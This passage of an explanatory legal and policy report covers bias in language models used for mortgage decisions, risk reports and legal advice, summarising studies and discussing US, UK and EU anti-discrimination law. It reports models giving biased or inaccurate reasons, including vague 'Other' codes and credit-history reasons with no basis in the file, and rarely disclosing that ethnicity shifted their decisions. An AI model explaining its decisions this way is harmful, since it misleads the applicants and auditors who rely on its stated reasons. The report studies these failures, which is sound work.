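Those models are now old, and later results are mixed. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), the Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to Google's Gemma 3 12B. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name sounded Black or White. The researchers found no gap in approvals or in the model's confidence. But the model's internal calculations still differed depending on the name, and by amplifying that difference the researchers could reverse nearly all the decisions in some sets. They also had another language model rewrite the prompt repeatedly until the decisions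 became biased, without asking for bias explicitly.

A hidden trace harms nobody by itself, so it is not evidence of discrimination. But it does mean a lender should repeat its tests whenever it changes the prompt or fine-tunes the model. The researchers forced the model to answer only A or B, so the experiment cannot show whether its explanations would have been equal.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 6 percentage points more often for applicants from an ethnic minority than for identical White applicants. It mentioned ethnicity in only 1.7% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564 and requested $115,486 for a motorcycle. The model questioned the income for one ethnicity but not the other. If a notice cited doubts about income, the reason would look specific and sensible.

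*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) measured the reasons language models gave as well as their decisions. The study used 8,373 mortgage applications that real lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with large minority populations. Four small open-weight models assessed each application twice, once with the real neighbourhood's minority share and relative income, and once with figures from a mostly White neighbourhood nearby with a similar income. When a model refused an application, it chose its reasons from nine standard codes.

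One column of the table gives the average gap in refusal rates. The others count the combinations of state and minority group, out of 15, in which the minority version did significantly worse. The two columns about reasons include only applications that the model refused in both versions.

| Model | Average gap in refusals (points) | Refused more often | Given more reasons | Given "Other" more often |
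|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| Llama Open Finance 8B | 8.8 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | 2 | 12 | 11 |

Mistral 7B's decisions would pass most tests for discrimination. But when it refused applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it included "Other" among its reasons 51.3% of the time, compared with 7.7% when it refused the same applications with a White neighbourhood's figures. An applicant cannot correct or dispute "Other", and a notice that gave only that reason would almost certainly be too vague. Mistral usually listed more specific reasons as well.

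Some of the specific reasons had no basis in the file. Llama Open Finance 8B, a version of Llama adapted for finance, gave credit history as a reason more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit history information.

Instructions against bias worked less well than they had for Bowen and colleagues. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Telling Qwen2.5 7B to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act made it less specific about minority neighbourhoods, for which it then gave "Other" more often in all 15 combinations.

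These gaps may not be typical of real lenders. The prompts left out credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The researchers also used a chat format that most of the models had not been trained on, and they did not measure the effect of harmless changes to the prompt. A lender has little reason to tell an underwriting model a neighbourhood's minority share. A lender that refused loans on that basis would be redlining, a classic form of discrimination. But the Mistral result is good evidence that equal decisions can come with unequal reasons, which a lender would miss if it tested only approvals.

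### How lenders test their models

Lenders have more experience testing for discrimination than most employers do. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders do this testing. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a team dedicated to it. Methods varied, but a typical process began with sorting models by risk, so that the models closest to the customer got the most attention.

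The team then reviewed the model's inputs. Some lenders kept green, yellow and red lists of inputs and banned those on the red list because they revealed or closely tracked a protected trait. For the riskiest models, the team also tested for disparate impact. Common measures were the impact ratio and the gap between two groups' average scores relative to the spread of scores.

Lenders often don't know an applicant's race, so many estimate it from surname and address with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and a Black American is three times as likely as a White American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The method would then give a 75% chance that the applicant is Black. Such estimates are useful for comparing large groups but can be wrong about individuals.

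If the team found a disparity, it usually looked for a less discriminatory model. The most common method was to remove one input at a time, retrain the model and see whether the disparity shrank. Several interviewees thought this method was outdated for complex models. A few lenders instead built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest one whose performance was within 1–2% of the best.

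Managers often resisted even small losses of accuracy. One interviewee described modellers who objected to a change of 0.000001 in a standard measure of how well a model separates good borrowers from bad ones. Many lenders also kept race and sex data from model developers to avoid disparate treatment. One engineer said developers might be told to change a model without being allowed to see what was wrong with it.

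A lending model that leaves out race and sex can still misjudge some groups' risk. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, examined about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lending platform whose underwriting model excluded both. The model overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Including race and sex would correct these errors but would also mean treating applicants differently because of those traits. A woman refused a loan by such a model could receive a letter that faithfully explained her score, even though the score overstated her risk.

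Lenders could extend these tests to their letters at little cost. The New Jersey bank could estimate applicants' race and compare how often each group's letters match the SHAP numbers.

Whether lenders will do so probably depends on regulators. Interviewees told Black and colleagues that they worried more about routine examinations by regulators than about private lawsuits. One said that companies do this work "because they're afraid of regulation". The interviews took place before the CFPB removed the effects test, so some of these programmes may have shrunk since.

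### The Earnest settlement

State officials can apply some of that pressure. In July 2025 Earnest Operations, a student loan company, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle several allegations about its lending. The allegations and the settlement are in the state Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denies the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

The main variable at issue was the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. Until September 2017, Earnest used it to score applicants for student loan refinancing, so an applicant could lose points because other people from the same college had defaulted. The Attorney General alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, in both approvals and loan terms, but the settlement does not give the size of the gap. Earnest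 also automatically refused applicants without at least a green card until June 2023, and it allegedly failed to test its models for disparate impact.

The allegations about notices are closest to the problem of unequal explanations. Employees who refused an application chose the reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out some of the educational factors that the models used, so employees picked another reason. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the scoring model had refused the application without seeing how it had reached its result. A language model that receives only the outcome and the applicant's file has much the same limitation.

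Besides paying the money, Earnest agreed to:

- stop using the Cohort Default Rate and a college's rank in its models, and end the automatic refusals based on immigration status
- test its underwriting models for discrimination every year, and again after events such as a model update
- set up an oversight team and keep records of its underwriting decisions for four years
- use interpretable underwriting models, and be able to check the accuracy of each reason on every notice
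- report to the Attorney General on its compliance, with annual reports for three years after the first one.

A lender that checked every reason would catch the mistake in Latoya's letter. Only Earnest has a duty to do this, but other lenders can treat that duty as a guide to what a state regulator may expect.

*Disparate Impact Lives*, a briefing from the law firm Paul Hastings (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025), notes that states can enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as well as their own laws. The new Regulation B weakens the federal part of a claim like the one about the Cohort Default Rate, but it does not affect the allegations about inaccurate notices.

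### What a borrower can still claim

NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* confirms that the new rule left the notice requirements alone. A borrower who receives a poor explanation in December 2026 may have several claims:

| Problem | Claim | Loans covered | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reasons are false or too vague | Notice duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | All consumer credit | Her letter and the lender's real reasons |
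| The text is worse because of a protected trait | Disparate treatment under the same Act | All credit | A swap test and evidence of intent |
| A neutral practice gives her group worse reasons | Disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act | Mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans | Group figures and a specific practice |
| A neutral practice gives her group worse reasons | Disparate impact under state law | Depends on the state | Usually group figures and a specific practice |

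The Fair Housing Act is less helpful for challenging explanations than for challenging decisions. It forbids discrimination in making a mortgage available and in its terms but, unlike the credit act, does not mention "any aspect" of the transaction. A borrower would have to argue that the poor explanation made it harder for her to get a mortgage, for example by leading her to fix the wrong problem before she reapplied. The federal housing department also proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation, though NCLC points out that the Supreme Court's reading of the Act in *Inclusive Communities* does not depend on that regulation.

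State law matters most for car loans, credit cards and personal loans. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful in the state.

Latoya should usually start with the notice claim, because she needs to prove only that her own letter was wrong. She should keep the letter and, if the lender has not given its reasons, ask for them within 60 days. If the case goes to court, she can ask for the SHAP numbers, the prompt and the bank's checks on its letters. Those records may show that the same mistake affected many other women, which would give her evidence for a discrimination claim that her letter alone could not.

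## Applying the steps to courts, sentencing and legal advice

Judges, probation officers and parole boards can take away people's freedom, yet American law makes it harder to challenge unintended discrimination by these officials than by an employer. If a county's language model writes worse reports about Black defendants and nobody intended this, those defendants usually have no federal claim.

A model's text can enter a legal case in three ways:

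- **Risk reports.** A probation officer may ask a model to summarise a defendant's history and risk of reoffending for a judge who is deciding on bail, a sentence or parole. The judge reads this before deciding, as a recruiter reads a summary.
- **Draft reasons.** A judge who has already decided may ask a model to write up the reasons. They come too late to change that decision, but a higher court will rely on them in an appeal.
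- **Advice to the public.** A tenant or defendant may ask a chatbot about their rights. No official is involved, so the harm lies in what the person then does or fails to do, such as missing a deadline.

### Dialect and hypothetical verdicts

The best-known evidence on verdicts comes from *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect* (2024). Hofmann and colleagues gave language models tweets in African American English or Standard American English and presented the tweets as a defendant's words. The prompts did not mention race or give any other evidence. The models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of Standard American English 62.1% of the time. When the crime was first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of Standard American English speakers. This evidence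 is now old, since the newest model tested was GPT-4, and the test differs from a real trial because the models had only tweets to judge from.

More recent studies suggest that models still penalise African American English, although they did not test verdicts. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models rated texts in the dialect as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated. Sixteen also rated the writers as less intelligent, and the difference was significant for 11 of them. A probation office that asks a model to summarise a defendant's letter to the judge is giving it a similar task.

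*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that ten models associated both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives about housing applicants. The models did not consistently penalize Standard Nigerian English in the same way, which suggests that they respond to a dialect's prestige as well as to the speaker's identity. The main finding of *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) matters less for sentencing than for hiring, since a judge usually considers one defendant at a time.

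An audit that only swaps names would miss bias triggered by dialect. This bias is also harder to challenge legally, because a model that writes worse reports about anyone who uses a certain dialect is applying a neutral criterion that harms one race more than others. The US Constitution rarely forbids that.

### Explanations of legal decisions and legal advice

Veldanda directly tested explanations of legal decisions, using 20 templates that ask a model to explain a person's risk classification. These templates produced his largest gaps on two measures. GPT-OSS 120B's faithfulness proxy had an average gap of 0.503, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's paired texts differed in reading level by an average of 4.95 school grades.

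Each figure comes from about 20 pairs. Like his main results, it doesn't show which text in a pair scored higher, and it has no baseline for random variation. The reading-level formula adds 0.39 of a grade for each word added to the average sentence length, so a difference of 13 words would produce the whole gap. A model could create that difference by formatting one text as a list without full stops, which software may count as a single long sentence.

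Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, came closer to testing advice as people receive it. They added a legal question to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. One question was "Can I refuse to let my employer track my location through my phone?" They measured how likely Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B were to answer yes or no, and counted an answer as favourable if it supported the user against the other side.

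Qwen3 gave more favourable answers to Black users than to White users, and less favourable answers to users of mixed ethnicity. Llama 3 showed no consistent ethnic difference but favoured women and non-binary people over men. Across all the groups, the effects tended to go in opposite directions in the two models. The average effects look small, at most a few percentage points.

A favourable answer can be wrong. If a chatbot tells Latoya that she can refuse the tracking when she can't, she may lose her job. Kearney and colleagues measured whether answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. They also chose the legal questions each model was least sure about, which probably made the answers easier to sway. Nearly all the Black participants came from Africa, so the results provide little evidence about African Americans.

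*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) is more relevant to draft reasons for judgment, because judges often have to decide whether someone behaved reasonably. It compared models' judgements of reasonableness with those of different demographic groups. Models rarely matched any one group closely on a particular question, but across all the questions, every model's judgements were somewhat closer to those of the same groups than to those of others.

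We have good evidence that current models rate some dialects lower, but very little evidence on whether they give speakers of those dialects worse legal advice or worse risk reports.

### Why the Constitution requires a purpose

The constitutional guarantee of equal protection binds courts, police forces and probation offices. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police in Washington, D.C., challenged a written test that they failed about four times as often as White applicants. The Supreme Court held that a disproportionate effect does not by itself violate the Constitution, and that the claimant must prove a discriminatory purpose.

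*McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) applied this to sentencing. A Georgia jury had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a White police officer. He relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases, which found that defendants were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence if the victim was White, after accounting for dozens of other factors. The Court assumed that the study was sound but ruled against him, five to four. Stanford Law School's *The California Racial Justice Act of 2020, Explained* (2024) explains that a defendant must prove that the decision-makers in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose.

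A swap test could give a defendant better evidence than McCleskey had, because an expert can rerun Latoya's risk report under Todd's name, while nobody could retry McCleskey's case before the same jury with a Black victim. Latoya would still have to connect the result to someone's discriminatory purpose, and the county can reply that no official knew names affected the model's output.

Her position is much stronger if the county included her race in the prompt. The county has then classified her by race and must satisfy strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. Otherwise, she can ask the court to infer a discriminatory purpose from the circumstances. *Arlington Heights* (1977) allows courts to consider the size of the effect, the history behind a decision and any departure from the usual procedure. Knowing about a disparity does not prove a discriminatory purpose, but if the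 county skipped its normal testing after an audit found a disparity, that could be evidence of one.

### The end of the Title VI effects rules

Many state courts and police forces receive federal money, so Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to them. The statute forbids only intentional discrimination, but since 1966 the Justice Department's regulations had also forbidden running a programme in ways that had a discriminatory effect.

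After *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), only federal agencies could enforce those regulations. Martha Sandoval had challenged Alabama's policy of giving its driving test only in English. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that private individuals could not sue under Title VI over unintended effects. It assumed, without deciding, that the regulations were valid.

The Department of Justice (2025) then repealed its effects rules on 10 December 2025. It argued that the rules forbade conduct the statute permits, and it raised much the same constitutional objection that the Office of Legal Counsel later raised to effects claims under Title VII. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) made the same change to its own regulations in June. A defendant can still sue under Title VI for intentional discrimination, but she can no longer ask the Justice Department to act on the effects of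 a county's risk reports.

State law sometimes goes further. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003, for example, forbids state and local governments from using methods that have a discriminatory effect because of race, and lets individuals sue.

### What Loomis required of an unexplained score

A defendant may do better to argue that the report is unreliable, since this does not require a comparison with anyone else. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial program that had rated Eric Loomis a high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the score when sending him to prison. The program's developer kept its method secret, and Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, because he could not check the score.

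The court upheld his sentence. It reasoned that he could check the facts behind the score, which came from public records and his own answers, and could argue that the score was wrong. But it also set limits:

- A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that support the sentence independently.
- Any report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that the method is secret, that the score is based on data about groups, and that nobody had validated it for Wisconsin's population.
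- The report must also warn that some studies had raised questions about whether the program rated minority defendants as too risky.

*Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts, and a warning may not do much if judges follow the text anyway. A language model's report would also need more than the COMPAS warnings. If the report left out Latoya's steady job but mentioned Todd's, she would not discover this by checking the facts that went into the model. She would need to see the report itself, and ideally the prompt.

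If the report contains a false statement, she can also invoke *Townsend v. Burke* (1948), in which the Supreme Court held that a sentence based on materially untrue information violated due process when the defendant had no lawyer to correct it. Courts have since applied the principle more widely. She would have to show that the judge relied on the false statement.

Reasons that a model drafts for a judge are harder to challenge. American judges are immune from damages claims over their judicial decisions, so the usual remedy is an appeal. If a judge chose the sentence first and then asked a model for plausible grounds, the appeal court would be reviewing reasons that did not produce the sentence, and the defendant would probably never find out.

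### California's Racial Justice Act

California passed its Racial Justice Act in 2020 to reject *McCleskey*, as the Death Penalty Information Center's *Governor Newsom Signs Major Amendments to California's Racial Justice Act into Law* (2025) explains. Defendants do not have to prove intent under the Act. The California Legislature's *AB 1071* (2025), whose amendments took effect in January 2026, allows two main kinds of claim.

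The first concerns biased conduct or language by a judge, a lawyer in the case, a police officer involved in it, an expert witness or a juror. A language model is not on this list, so Latoya would have to show that one of these people adopted its words, for example by reading the model's description of her to the jury. A prosecutor who did this might answer that the Act allows people to relate someone else's language when it is relevant to the case.

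The Act defines racially discriminatory language as words that, to an objective observer, explicitly or implicitly appeal to racial bias. Evidence that particular words appear disproportionately in cases with defendants of one race is relevant to whether those words are discriminatory, and an audit can supply it. If a county's reports call 30 of 200 Black defendants "predatory", but only 4 of 200 White defendants facing similar charges, the count would help to show that the word is discriminatory.

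But the Act covers what people say rather than what they leave out, and a report that dismissed Latoya in one bland line would contain no language that appeals to bias.

The second kind of claim is statistical. A defendant can show that people of her race in the same county more often receive more serious charges or longer sentences than others in a similar position. The difference doesn't have to be statistically significant, though the prosecution can defeat the claim by proving race-neutral reasons. Because these provisions concern differences in charges, convictions and sentences, not explanations, a gap in the quality of risk reports would be useful mainly as evidence of why the sentences differed.

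Statistical claims have rarely succeeded so far. CURB's *AB 1958 Kalra Fact Sheet* (2026) counts only four that courts appear to have fully decided, one in the defendant's favour. Stanford Law School's *Data Disparities and Discrimination* (2025) notes that the lawyers and judges involved typically have no training in statistics. The data may be getting easier to obtain. The Gault Center's *Castro v. Superior Court of Kern* (2026) summarises an unpublished appeal decision in which county statistics on murder charges and sentences were enough to entitle a Hispanic defendant to records about plea deals.

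The California Supreme Court first interpreted the Racial Justice Act on 1 June 2026, in four cases. In *People v. Bankston* (Kruger, 2026), the court reversed a death sentence but upheld the convictions. The prosecutor had compared the defendant, a Black man, to a "Bengal tiger" (California Courts Newsroom, *California's Racial Justice Act Goes to Court*, 2026). In another case, the court held that calling a Black defendant a "wolf in sheep's clothing" did not violate the Act because the phrase is common and neutral.

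The court also held that biased language in a trial held before the Act does not overturn the judgment if the prosecution proves beyond reasonable doubt that the language was harmless, the Daily Journal's *Justices clarify and narrow path for Racial Justice Act claims* (2026) reports. The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation's *California Supreme Court Rejects Automatic Reversal in Racial Justice Act Cases* (2026), a statement from a group that opposes the Act, notes that the court left the rule for newer trials open. The rule for newer trials will apply to any case about a language model's text.

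California's constitution may provide another exception. On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a brief arguing that the state's death penalty is unconstitutional as applied, because it creates a significant risk of racially biased sentences. *AG Concludes Racial Bias in the Death Penalty Violates California Constitution* (Urell, 2026) cites research finding that killing a White person at least doubles a defendant's odds of being sentenced to death, and may raise them almost ninefold. This kind of evidence failed in *McCleskey*. The court has not yet ruled on the California challenge.

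### Britain's duty to check for bias

British public bodies have to look for discrimination before anyone proves it. The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act, requires them to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity.

The Court of Appeal applied this to software in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020). The police had scanned Ed Bridges' face with live facial recognition while he was out in Cardiff and again at a protest. They broke the law because they had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, even though nobody proved that it was. The manufacturer would not release details of its training data, for commercial reasons. The court found this understandable but held that it did not excuse the police from their duty.

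A probation service that buys a language model to write risk reports should therefore test the reports for differences between groups, or have someone independent test them. If the vendor refuses to allow testing, the service may have to choose another product. The duty concerns the process rather than the result, so a service that finds a gap and considers it properly might still lawfully use the model. Someone who wants to enforce the duty must apply for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. They cannot claim damages for the breach alone.

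The duty does not apply to judges' judicial work or to work that others do on a judge's instructions. A probation service might argue that this exempts a report the court ordered, but that argument is weaker for the earlier decision to buy the tool, which no judge ordered. The Equality Act's ban on discrimination in public functions has a similar judicial exception.

A defendant who received worse reasons from a judge would have to appeal. She could rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial, including adequate reasons, and forbids states to discriminate in securing that right. In *D.H. v Czech Republic* (2007), which concerned Roma children in special schools, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that statistics can help prove indirect discrimination, even if no one intended to discriminate.

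### Justice systems on the EU's high-risk list

The EU's race equality directive does not list criminal justice among the areas it covers. The AI Act does cover it, and from December 2027 its high-risk duties will apply to several uses, including:

- systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts
- systems with a similar use in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration
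- systems that law enforcement bodies use to assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, or to evaluate how reliable evidence is.

"Law enforcement" here includes bodies that carry out criminal penalties, so the list should cover a probation service's risk reports. The Act separately bans predicting that someone will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits.

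A tool that finds legal grounds for a judge's decision is high-risk, but one that only corrects the grammar of the judge's finished reasons probably is not, because the Act exempts some systems that improve completed human work. Its preamble also excludes purely administrative tasks, such as anonymising judgments. A chatbot that advises the public is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses unless it also serves a listed purpose. The Act's right to an explanation covers only decisions made using systems on that list.

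### The same gap in a risk report and in a chatbot

Suppose a model mentions a defendant's steady job in 85% of its risk reports about White defendants and 70% of those about similar Black defendants. Suppose also that a charity's free chatbot, built on the same model, mentions the deadline for contesting an eviction to 85% of White tenants and 70% of Black tenants. Both gaps are well above the noise baseline.

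| Law | Risk report to a judge | Free advice chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | Applies, but requires a discriminatory purpose | Generally does not bind a private charity |
| Title VI | Intentional discrimination only, if the public body receives federal money | Intentional discrimination only, if the charity receives federal money |
| California's Racial Justice Act | Applies to biased language that a listed person uses, and to unequal charges or sentences | Does not apply |
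| Britain's public sector equality duty | Applies to the service that buys the tool, but not to the judge | Applies only if the charity carries out a public function |
| Britain's ban on indirect discrimination | The judicial exception may block a claim | Applies, even though the service is free |
| EU AI Act | High-risk from December 2027 | Not on the high-risk list |

The gap in the risk reports is more serious, because a judge may imprison someone after reading one. If the race label caused the gap, an American defendant has a plausible constitutional claim, particularly if the county put that label in the prompt. If dialect caused it, she probably has no federal discrimination claim. She should instead challenge the report as incomplete and ask the judge to consider her job before passing sentence.

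The chatbot does less harm to each person, but if hearing about the deadline raises a tenant's chance of responding in time from 50% to 80%, the 15-point gap means that about 45 more of every 1,000 Black tenants will miss it. In the United States, those tenants would usually need evidence of intent, or a state law that covers unequal effects on customers, to have a discrimination claim. In Britain, a tenant who missed the deadline because the chatbot didn't mention it could sue the charity for indirect discrimination, whether the model reacted to her dialect or to something else more common in her group. The charity would then have to justify using that model.
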